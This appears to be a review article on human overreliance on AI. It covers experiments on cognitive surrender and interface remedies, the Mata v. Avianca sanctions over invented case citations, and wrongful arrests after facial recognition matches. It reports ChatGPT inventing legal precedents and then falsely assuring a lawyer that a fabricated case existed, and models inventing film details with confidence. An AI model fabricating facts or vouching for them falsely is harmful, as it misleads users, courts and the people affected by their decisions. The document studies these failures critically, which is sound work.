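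A better test would compare the chatbot with another source of the same answers, such as a human expert or a printed answer sheet. Shaw and Nave didn't make this comparison. When The Capitol Forum's interviewer asked whether people surrender to human experts in the same way, Nave said that AI is easy to use and available at all hours. That may explain why people consult AI more often, but it doesn't show that they think differently once they have its answer.

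*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Shaw and Nave also did not test whether a chatbot's human-like manner causes cognitive surrender. It describes evidence that people who attribute emotions and feelings to an AI are, if anything, slightly less inclined to take its advice, and that the AI's perceived competence matters more. Lee and See's account of trust would predict something similar. Cognitive surrender is a useful name for a kind of behaviour, but Shaw and Nave's experiments don't establish that a third system is needed to explain it.

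### When surrender makes sense

Shaw and Nave concede that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and their results support this more strongly than the word "surrender" suggests. In the first study, people solved 71.0% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right, 31.5% when it was wrong, and 45.8% when they worked alone. If people behave the same way with a chatbot that is right in a share *p* of cases, their overall accuracy is 71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*), which exceeds 45.8% whenever *p* is above about 36%. Even a chatbot that was wrong half the time therefore helped slightly overall.

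Participants with payment and feedback were better at the puzzles, and the same calculation gives a threshold of about 53% for them. A chatbot that was wrong half the time did not benefit them.

If the chatbot were right 95% of the time, people who behaved as in the first study would solve about 69% of the puzzles. Underreliance would then be the larger problem, because leaving the chat closed on nearly half the puzzles would lower their score far more than following the chatbot's rare mistakes. But this calculation considers only accuracy, and Shaw also worries that people may lose skills or control over their decisions.

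The experiments are weak evidence of how often people accept wrong answers from current chatbots in daily life. The researchers had to instruct GPT-4o to get the puzzles wrong. A chatbot that errs less often gives its users fewer mistakes to accept, though they may also check it less. In real use, many wrong answers also take much longer to check than the answer to a puzzle about the price of a ball. Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, quotes Shaw describing the experiments as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI.

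### Giving up on "I don't know"

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the chatbot's wrong answers matched the mistakes people were likely to make on their own, and the researchers did not measure how often people declined to answer. Experiments from July 2026 differed on both points. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

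The researchers chose film details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash from the Chinese company StepFun, was almost always wrong. More advanced models were often right about the same films. However, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question, which asked what vehicle a character in an Italian comedy drives.

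Each person answered six questions. In Study 1a, those with access to AI could send each question to the live model, which failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. Study 1b and the later experiments avoided this problem by using stored replies from the same model. In Studies 2 to 4, half of the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining to answer. In Study 3, they saw a reminder of these terms with every question. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI answers increasingly do in search engines, rather than only when people asked for it.

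| Experiment | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 35.7% | 6.4% | – | – |
| Study 1b | 43.6% | 2.6% | – | – |
| Study 2, no money at stake | 17.3% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 10.0% |
| Study 2, money at stake | 21.1% | 1.8% | 33.4% | 17.3% |
| Study 3, no money at stake | 31.7% | 1.7% | 27.8% | 10.5% |
| Study 3, money at stake | 40.7% | 7.8% | 26.9% | 16.0% |
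| Study 4, no money at stake | 34.5% | 1.2% | 27.1% | 7.2% |
| Study 4, money at stake | 39.3% | 7.1% | 27.1% | 14.3% |

With access to AI, people almost stopped saying "I don't know", whether they asked for the advice or simply saw it on the screen. They also became less accurate. Without money at stake, people got 27.5% of answers right when they had no AI and 9.2% when they did, so the advice must have replaced many answers that they would have gotten right. Two of the 18 stored replies, which described a green turtle and a white uniform, contained an answer that the researchers accepted as correct. People with AI therefore did no better than someone who copied every reply, who could have scored up to about 11%.

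Study 2 also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without money at stake, confidence averaged 29.6 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it. This 46-point rise is far larger than the 12-point rise in Shaw and Nave's first study. One likely reason is that most participants in the film experiments had little basis for confidence without the AI, because people can work out the price of a ball by reasoning but have to remember a film.

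Money at stake made people somewhat more careful. In Study 2 they requested advice on 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44, and in Study 3 on 4.53 instead of 5.27. Those with AI also gave more correct answers in all three experiments. In Studies 3 and 4 they more often declined to answer, though still on fewer than 8% of questions. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but they found no evidence of this in any of the three experiments. Where money increased that willingness, it did so by a similar amount with or without AI.

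They suggest that a fluent answer may lower the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. That would be more worrying than ordinary misplaced trust, but the results don't separate the two. Under the payment rule, people should answer whenever they think their chance of being right is above 50%. With money at stake, people with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5. If that number reflects how likely they thought they were to be right, answering was a sensible choice based on a false belief about the AI. They had no feedback to correct the belief, and it cost them money. At the rates in the table, six questions in Study 2 led to an average loss of about 38 cents with AI and 7 cents without it.

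Marcoccia and colleagues argue that such deference is unusual. In earlier research, people who received advice typically moved only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards the adviser's. But people can often adjust a number partway, which they can't do with an answer like the colour of a uniform. Many participants may also have had no answer of their own.

The researchers leave open whether people trusted the AI, felt they had less to lose by answering, or stopped questioning themselves because the reply was fluent. They also haven't tested whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers by as much. With such an AI, answering more often would be partly a benefit, and the harm would depend on whether people could still recognise questions that neither they nor the AI could answer.

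## Interfaces designed to make people check the AI

The people who copied a chatbot's wrong answer to a puzzle could have checked it in seconds, but nothing on the screen made them do so. Designers have tried to encourage checking with interfaces that make people think before they can accept an answer. Other interfaces explain the answer, show the evidence for it, state how certain the AI is, warn that the AI can be wrong, or let it decline to answer.

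*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of such remedies, distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. A person may doubt an answer and never check it, or check it and miss the error. Nearly all the studies reviewed measured reliance, and few measured doubt or checking directly, so when a remedy fails, it is often unclear whether people never doubted the answer or couldn't find the error.

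### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is an interface feature that makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer, for example by requiring them to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Medicine and aviation had long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for a similar purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to overreliance on AI in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), where people made decisions about nutrition with an AI's suggestions. According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), forcing reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

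Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer suits a single choice, but chatbots now write whole documents. Ghosh and colleagues therefore tested forcing questions on AI-assisted writing. Their 214 participants each reviewed five pieces of work, including an analysis of product reviews and a persuasive essay. For each piece, the AI presented a plan and a draft that followed it. The researchers had planted an error in three of the five plans (a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant steps), and the draft repeated it. Participants gave a first opinion, answered a forcing question, and then wrote feedback. The researchers counted feedback that accepted a faulty plan or draft as overreliance.

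The "assumptions" question asked people to pick a step of the plan and identify what the AI had taken for granted. The "what if" question asked them to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

People who answered the assumptions question overrelied least, and those who answered the "what if" question overrelied most. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant, so neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance, but the results are equally compatible with the "what if" question making people somewhat worse at finding errors.

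The paper's appendix also contradicts its main results, in which the assumptions group judged the AI's work most accurately. A statistical model in the appendix, which adjusts for differences between participants, gives that group the lowest accuracy, at 33%, compared with 52% for people with no forcing question. A reversed label might explain this, because the model also shows people doing better on the faulty drafts, while the main results show them doing worse. Until the discrepancy is resolved, the experiment is weak evidence for either question.

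The study is better evidence that people can't easily tell which interface helps them. Participants rated the two questions together as significantly more helpful than either one alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance. Blanchard and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in an experiment on AI search, where participants reported a more satisfying experience even when their decisions were less accurate.

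When people write with AI, the concern is often that its wording and ideas will replace their own, and there is no planted error to find. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) introduces an editor that shows writers in real time how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestion. Only four students tried it, and they seemed to become more aware of what they were reusing.

### Explanations and the cost of checking

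Explanations can make a bad answer more convincing, even though they should help people spot it. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), described by Blanchard and colleagues, explanations alone made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Welzel and Vincent, offer a reason. A person who receives an answer can accept it, check it, or do the task themselves. Accepting takes the least effort, so people check only when checking is easy enough, or the stakes are high enough, to justify it. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easier than doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes. If an AI draws its route through a difficult maze, a person can see whether the line crosses a wall, which is much easier than finding a route. A written diagnosis is much harder to check, as the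 trials with doctors suggested.

### Richer advice about used cars

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a good test of this argument. In the experiment, 240 people in Germany and Austria each judged whether the prices in 16 used-car listings were reasonable or too high. All had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but none was a professional. Each listing came with photographs, specifications and an AI's verdict. Three independent experts had determined the right answers.

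The researchers got the verdicts by asking GPT-5.1 about each car three times. One query included only the photographs, another only the specifications, and the third included both and produced the overall verdict. Some participants saw only the overall verdict. Others also saw the separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, a written explanation, or all of these. The overall verdict was right for exactly 75% of the listings.

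The table gives the results for the four displays. The middle two rates for following and rejecting advice are calculated from the published shares of all judgements.

| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 36.3% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 71.8% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
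| With separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

People who saw the richest display judged more cars correctly than those who saw only the overall verdict, but they also accepted more of the AI's mistakes. This is possible because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. Out of 100 listings, 75 come with right advice and 25 with wrong advice, so the share of correct judgements is:

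- with the plainest display, 0.75 × 67.8 + 0.25 × 43.8 = 50.9 + 10.9 = 61.8;
- with the richest display, 0.75 × 77.4 + 0.25 × 35.4 = 58.0 + 8.9 = 66.9.

With the richest display, people gained about 7 correct judgements per 100 by following more of the right advice, and lost about 2 by rejecting less of the wrong advice. The share of wrong advice they accepted rose from 56.2% to 64.6%. The total score doesn't show this, as was also the case with Skitka's automated aid.

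The gain also depends on the AI's accuracy. If people responded the same way to an AI that was right in a share *p* of cases, the richest display would add 9.6*p* points and subtract 8.4(1 − *p*), so it would lower total accuracy whenever *p* was below about 47%. The AI was actually right in 75% of cases, and a person who copied every verdict without looking at the car would have been more accurate than all four groups. Mishra and colleagues call this pattern the blind-adherence paradox, a term from earlier work. An interface can improve results just by making people agree more often with an AI that is usually right.

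Across the four displays, the rise in following right advice was statistically significant, but the fall in rejecting wrong advice was not. When the researchers pooled the groups, those that saw separate verdicts rejected wrong advice significantly less often than those that didn't (35.8% compared with 41.9%). Explanations lowered the rejection rate only from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could easily be chance.

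On listings where the separate verdicts agreed, showing them raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the rate at which they rejected wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. Mishra and colleagues had instead expected a visible conflict to make people more cautious.

The researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether its separate verdicts agreed or not. Agreement was therefore no guide to whether the advice was right. Participants could not have known this, and they received no feedback that would have helped them learn it. It was reasonable to assume that agreement made the advice more likely to be right, because in ordinary life that is often true of two sources that agree. But both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake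 in each.

The argument about the effort of checking explains part of this result. The separate verdicts and explanations described how the system had reached its answer, but gave no new evidence of what the car was worth. To check them, people had to appraise the car, which was already their task. By that argument, such information shouldn't help people tell right advice from wrong, and it barely did. With the plainest display, people accepted right advice about 12 percentage points more often than wrong advice, and with the richest, about 13 points. The argument doesn't explain why people accepted more advice of both kinds. To explain that, we have to assume that agreement and explanations also made the advice more persuasive.

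### Evidence next to the answer

If the effort of checking matters, giving people easy access to the evidence should help. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. An AI judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open the two documents on which the AI had based its verdict, and had five minutes to choose between using the verdict and doing more research. One group also received an explanation of the verdict, another received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third received neither.

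The AI was wrong on half of the claims. People used its verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. This gap of about 38 points is three times as large as the gap in the car study. That fits the argument that people rely on AI more selectively when checking it takes less effort, since participants could check a claim by reading two short documents. However, the tasks differ in other ways, and choosing "do more research" is easier than contradicting the AI outright. Every group also had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much they helped.

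Neither kind of explanation significantly changed how often people used wrong verdicts, but people who got one were less likely to open all the documents. In the two groups with explanations, 55% and 57% opened them all, compared with 83% of people without one. Some people seem to have read the explanation instead of the evidence, though this didn't measurably harm their decisions.

Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked on an AI's links only 10% to 28% of the time. The rate was probably higher here partly because the documents opened beside the answer instead of on another website. The task also encouraged reading. In early trial sessions without a time limit, people focused so much on the evidence that they neglected the AI, and the researchers redesigned the task to draw attention back to it.

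Displayed sources may also influence people who never open them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, although participants clicked on them only 22% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suggest that the names of credible sources, which the researchers had vetted, may have mattered more than their contents. If so, a chatbot could seem more credible by citing a respectable page that doesn't support its answer.

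### Warnings and stated uncertainty

A general disclaimer is the easiest remedy to add but one of the least effective. In a randomized trial by Kıyak and colleagues (2026), described by Blanchard and colleagues, medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as often with the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" as without it. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction in Skitka's simulated cockpit didn't help either, though warnings made people check more in at least one hiring experiment. A disclaimer applies equally to every answer, so even people who believe it don't know which answers to doubt.

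Expressing uncertainty about a particular answer is more useful. In research by Kim and colleagues (2024), phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, although the effect depended on the wording. But people also respond to uncertainty that is unrelated to accuracy. Warren and colleagues assigned high and low certainty to both right and wrong AI verdicts, and people used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones.

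Bo and colleagues (2025), whose study is also in the review by Blanchard and colleagues, gave 400 people logic questions and estimation problems. They compared a permanent disclaimer, highlighting on words the model was uncertain about, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions but generally didn't improve appropriate reliance, because people also rejected good advice. Some participants became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have, or after not relying on it when they should have.

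Telling people specifically where an AI system tends to fail looks more promising. When Cabrera and colleagues (2023) did this, participants became better at finding the system's errors in three kinds of task.

These distinctions matter most for chatbots that speak for an organisation, such as an airline, a hospital or an employer. People use them to get something done, not to test their accuracy, and the organisation's name gives them a reason to believe the answer. The organisation may also undermine its disclaimer by marketing the chatbot as reliable. Blanchard and colleagues found few studies of such chatbots in real use, so most of the evidence comes from other settings. Organisations can't count on leaving the checking to their customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity. It held the airline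 responsible for the wrong information the chatbot gave a customer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

### An AI that declines to answer

An AI could also withhold the answers most likely to be wrong, but this may change how people treat the answers they do receive. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, with 455 people who each made eight decisions about personal finance. They chose an option, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their choice. One group received advice on every decision. The other group was told that the AI would advise when its input would be beneficial, and saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers compared how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where both groups received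 advice.

The effect depended on how people rated their own financial skills. Among the 30% or so with the highest ratings, acceptance was 38.2% when the AI always advised and 53.3% when it sometimes declined. Among everyone else, it was 73.4% and 68.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts also found the selective AI less tiring. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that constant advice tires these people because they must keep comparing it with their own opinion, but in their analysis the reduced burden accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the 15-point increase.

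All of the advice in the experiment was sound and the AI declined at random, so the results show that declining can reduce underreliance among confident people, but not that it reduces overreliance. Some of the benefit would disappear if those people also became more willing to accept wrong advice. If their acceptance of wrong answers rose in the same proportion, from 38.2% to 53.3%, the AI would have to withhold more than 28% of its wrong answers before people accepted fewer of them in total (1 − 38.2 ÷ 53.3 = 0.28).

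### What friction costs

Every check takes time and effort. Warren and colleagues' participants spent an average of 30 minutes on a session covering only eight claims. In Ghosh and colleagues' interviews with another 12 people, one called the assumptions question "more annoying than helpful" and another said the "what if" question interrupted their thinking. Annoyance can defeat the purpose of a check. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes findings that cognitive forcing can make automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. In a field study that Wolczynski and colleagues cite, radiologists in two of three departments found weighing the AI's advice so burdensome that they stopped using it.

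Friction can also make people reject right answers, although Ghosh and colleagues found no significant increase in this. If adding friction to the richest display in the car study made people behave like those who saw the plainest one, then for every 100 listings they would accept about 2 fewer wrong verdicts but reject about 7 more right ones. This would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong verdict did at least three and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is plausible when people are checking a scan for cancer, but unlikely when they are judging the price of a used car.

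Designers can reduce this burden by interrupting people only when the AI is likely to be wrong. *Who Does What?* mentions proposals for such "selective frictions", and Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate verdicts only when they conflict and explaining what the conflict means for reliability. They haven't tested this, and it would help only if conflicts accompany errors. The traffic-light colours that improved doctors' diagnoses similarly depended on other models detecting ChatGPT's mistakes. A poor signal could do harm, because people in the car and fact-checking experiments acted on agreement and certainty that were unrelated to whether the AI was right.

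## Lawyers and police officers who acted on AI output without checking it

Lawyers and police officers already work under rules that create the kind of friction designers try to add to interfaces. American court rules require lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry into the law before filing a document, and many police departments forbid officers to treat a facial recognition match as proof of identity. Some lawyers and officers still acted on wrong AI output, and court records describe in unusual detail how it happened.

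### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed precedents showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit. Judge P. Kevin Castel described what Schwartz did next in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023).

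Schwartz had about 30 years' experience, all in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He first told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the limit, and it did so without citing any cases. When he then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, ChatGPT made them up. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document and filed it on 1 March. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked up any of the cases.

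Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew the filing that cited the cases. In April Judge Castel, whose own search had also failed, ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions. Schwartz compiled excerpts that ChatGPT had generated, and LoDuca presented them to the court in a sworn affidavit. Castel called the legal analysis in one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, "gibberish". It begins as a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's claim about an overbooked flight.

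Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available in the two main legal databases. His accounts conflict on when he asked. In May he cited the exchange as evidence that ChatGPT had assured him its content was reliable, which suggested that he had asked before relying on that content. In June he told the court that he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the case was fake. If the June account is true, ChatGPT's false assurance did not cause the error, because the invented cases were already before the court.

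Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. Schwartz had searched for *Varghese*, failed to find it and did not say so. LoDuca had sworn to papers without making any inquiry, and had falsely claimed to be on holiday to get more time. Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two men and their firm, and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented decision. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, and wrote that the record would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted the error when Avianca or the court first questioned the cases.

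### The cases since 2023

The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* he calls that assumption naive (Willison, 2025). By 23 November 2026, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases for his database of AI fabrications in court, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

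Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* mainly lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Many entries record a warning rather than a punishment. The database can't include fake citations that nobody noticed, so it doesn't show how often people who use AI in court fail to check its output.

Most of the people in it are not lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in October 2026 and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

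Lawyers can make the same mistake without opening a chatbot. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor in England had cited a precedent to the High Court that did not exist, apparently taken from an AI answer in an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the extract in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

The number of new cases may now be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, and he doesn't think there are many cases "all things considered". But part of the fall may only be a delay in recording, so the figures for recent quarters may still rise. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November but contained only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions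 were from earlier quarters.

Courts have imposed much heavier penalties than Castel's, although the median in the American lawyer cases with a recorded sum is only $3,000. The largest that Vaquill found is $110,204, in an Oregon case with orders in December 2025 and March 2026. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. A Canadian lawyer had to pay the profession's regulator $31,150 in costs, which an expert cited in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called the highest such figure in Canada. Clients can suffer too. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations. In New Mexico, a lawyer appealing against a murder conviction used police testimony that ChatGPT had invented, according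 to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

The size of a penalty is a poor guide to how carelessly a lawyer relied on AI, because it can also reflect how the lawyer behaved afterwards. In the Oregon case, the court found that deleting the fake cases while keeping the legal claims they supported was a cover-up. In two other cases from 2026, appeals judges wrote that they might have been, or probably would have been, more lenient if the lawyers had been open about what happened.

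### Why a check of a few minutes failed

Schwartz knew of free websites where he could enter a citation and read the decision. He looked for *Varghese* but couldn't find it. "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed," he recalled thinking. Search engines don't normally invent documents, so to someone who believed that ChatGPT was a search engine, a missing case would seem hard to obtain rather than fake.

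Castel didn't accept this as a full explanation, since Avianca's lawyers and the court had also failed to find the cases. But it could explain the first filing, and it shows that checking can fail because people need to know what kinds of error a system makes before they can recognise one.

LoDuca's mistake was instead to trust Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. The thought that the cases were bogus "never crossed my mind", he said. An admitted lawyer had to sign the document, which should have added a second check, but LoDuca assumed that Schwartz had already checked the cases.

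The way Schwartz used ChatGPT may also have discouraged doubt. He asked it to argue his side and then to supply supporting cases, so its answers were what he needed. He had less reason to scrutinise them than he would have had with a precedent that ruined his client's claim.

Lawyers can no longer plausibly claim not to know about invented citations, but some have a better excuse for trusting their tools. Roughly 30 to 40 of the American lawyer entries name a product sold for legal work. A lawyer who pays for such a product may reasonably expect it to be more accurate than a general chatbot, and so check it less. But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering.

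### Five months in jail after a false match

Police use facial recognition to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with a database of photographs. The software returns the faces that look most similar, even if the suspect is not in the database. An officer then has to find out whether any of those people could have committed the crime.

In April and May 2025, someone used a fake US Army identity card to take thousands of dollars from bank accounts in Fargo, North Dakota. Software belonging to a neighbouring police department matched surveillance images to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. Her lawyer says an officer looked at her social media, decided she matched well enough and obtained a warrant, according to FOX 29's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*.

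US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July while she was babysitting four children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She spent almost four months in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota at the end of October. PPC Land reports that the detective on her case didn't learn she was there until 5 December. Her bank records, which took five minutes to review, showed that she had been more than 1,200 miles away during the fraud. Prosecutors, police and a judge agreed to dismiss the charges on 23 December, and she left jail the next day.

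Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, learned only in March 2026 that the match had come from the neighbouring department's software, not a state database. His department had said a week earlier that it used the right safeguards, but Zibolski then apologised and admitted mistakes (Ratanpal, MPR News, 2026). Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September.

### The steps that police skipped

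There have been other cases like hers. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined records from 23 police departments that were detailed enough to show how officers had followed up matches. In 15 of those departments, across 12 states, officers had arrested people without independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own department's policy. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

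The Post had counted eight wrongful arrests by then. Police could probably have ruled out most of these people by checking alibis, comparing tattoos or following up other evidence. In New Jersey, officers arrested Nijeer Parks although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else. In Miami, the software correctly identified Jason Vernau as the man in a bank's video, but he was cashing a legitimate cheque, and nobody had checked the time of the transaction.

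Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) have since listed 14 known wrongful arrests that followed false matches. Their list leaves out Vernau, whose match was correct, and Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Including those two brings the total to at least 16 known cases. The true number is probably higher, because police rarely disclose that they used the software. Nobody can calculate how often officers rely on false matches, because nobody knows how many matches they investigated properly.

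In November 2026 a federal judge allowed Osorio's lawsuit to proceed, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. According to Osorio's complaint, Florence police had a policy against such arrests. The Post had already found four arrests there without independent corroboration, and the local prosecutor had defended letting officers use their common sense.

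Officers often did make one check, comparing the two faces themselves. A resemblance is weak evidence, because the software has already selected people who look alike. The software's ranking can also influence the comparison. The Post describes a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to wrongly declare a match when a computer had put the print at the top of its list.

### When a witness seems to confirm the match

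Police may also put the matched person's photograph in a lineup with pictures of other people, called fillers, and ask a witness to choose. A witness who picks the suspect does not independently confirm the software's match, because the software and the witness both pick someone who looks like the offender. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told the Post that police may in effect "trick" witnesses in this way without realising it.

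An example with invented numbers shows how much this can weaken the evidence. Suppose the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and a witness picks a guilty suspect 70% of the time. If police found the suspect through a fingerprint, an innocent suspect should look no more like the offender than the other people in the lineup do, and the witness might pick them 10% of the time. A positive identification then raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.1), or about 88%. If police found the suspect through facial recognition, an innocent suspect is a lookalike, whom the witness might pick 60% of the time. The same identification raises the probability only to 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.6), or about 54%.

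Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to tainted lineups. In New York in 2025, a woman picked Trevis Williams from six photographs after software had selected his mug shot. He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect, but he spent more than two days in jail. According to ZME Science, a police spokesman said the department never arrests anyone solely on the basis of facial recognition. That was true in this case because police also had the woman's identification, which the software's match had helped produce.

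Officers who believe a facial recognition match can influence a witness to confirm it. After an attack in St. Louis, software matched a blurry image of a partly covered face to Christopher Gatlin. The victim had a brain injury and told police that he remembered almost nothing. He discarded Gatlin's photograph and pointed to another man, but the detectives did not immediately accept his choice. One of them encouraged him to picture the men in a stocking cap, and he switched to Gatlin. That identification was the only evidence against Gatlin, who spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had removed an ankle monitor while on release. A judge later excluded the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

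A settlement with Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020, bars the city's officers from seeking a warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup. Indiana has passed a similar law.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

Seven of the eight people in the Post's investigation were Black. The software may be part of the reason, since federal tests in 2019 found that some programs misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as white men. Black people are also more likely to be in mug-shot databases (Fortune, 2025). Officers may also be more willing to believe a match that fits a stereotype. The arrest records aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but experiments have tested whether stereotypes affect how people use advice.

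*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which people made decisions about teachers after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first, with 605 participants, people followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second, with 904 participants, had the same result, but people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The paper calls this selective adherence.

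The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants. They also showed no special deference to the algorithm, but unlike the earlier participants, they did not follow stereotypical advice more often. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, but they had no comparable results from civil servants before the scandal to test this.

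These experiments tested whether people follow an algorithm more than a human expert. Someone can follow wrong advice from both, so the results don't show that officials are safe from overreliance. They do suggest that the danger depends on the content of the advice as well as its source. A detective who already finds a suspect plausible may ask fewer questions about the match, just as Schwartz may have asked fewer questions about cases that helped his client.

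### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

If the scandal did change how Dutch officials treated advice, awareness of a bias can sometimes reduce it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people who oversee those systems to remain aware of automation bias, which it describes as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Suppliers must also design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop the system.

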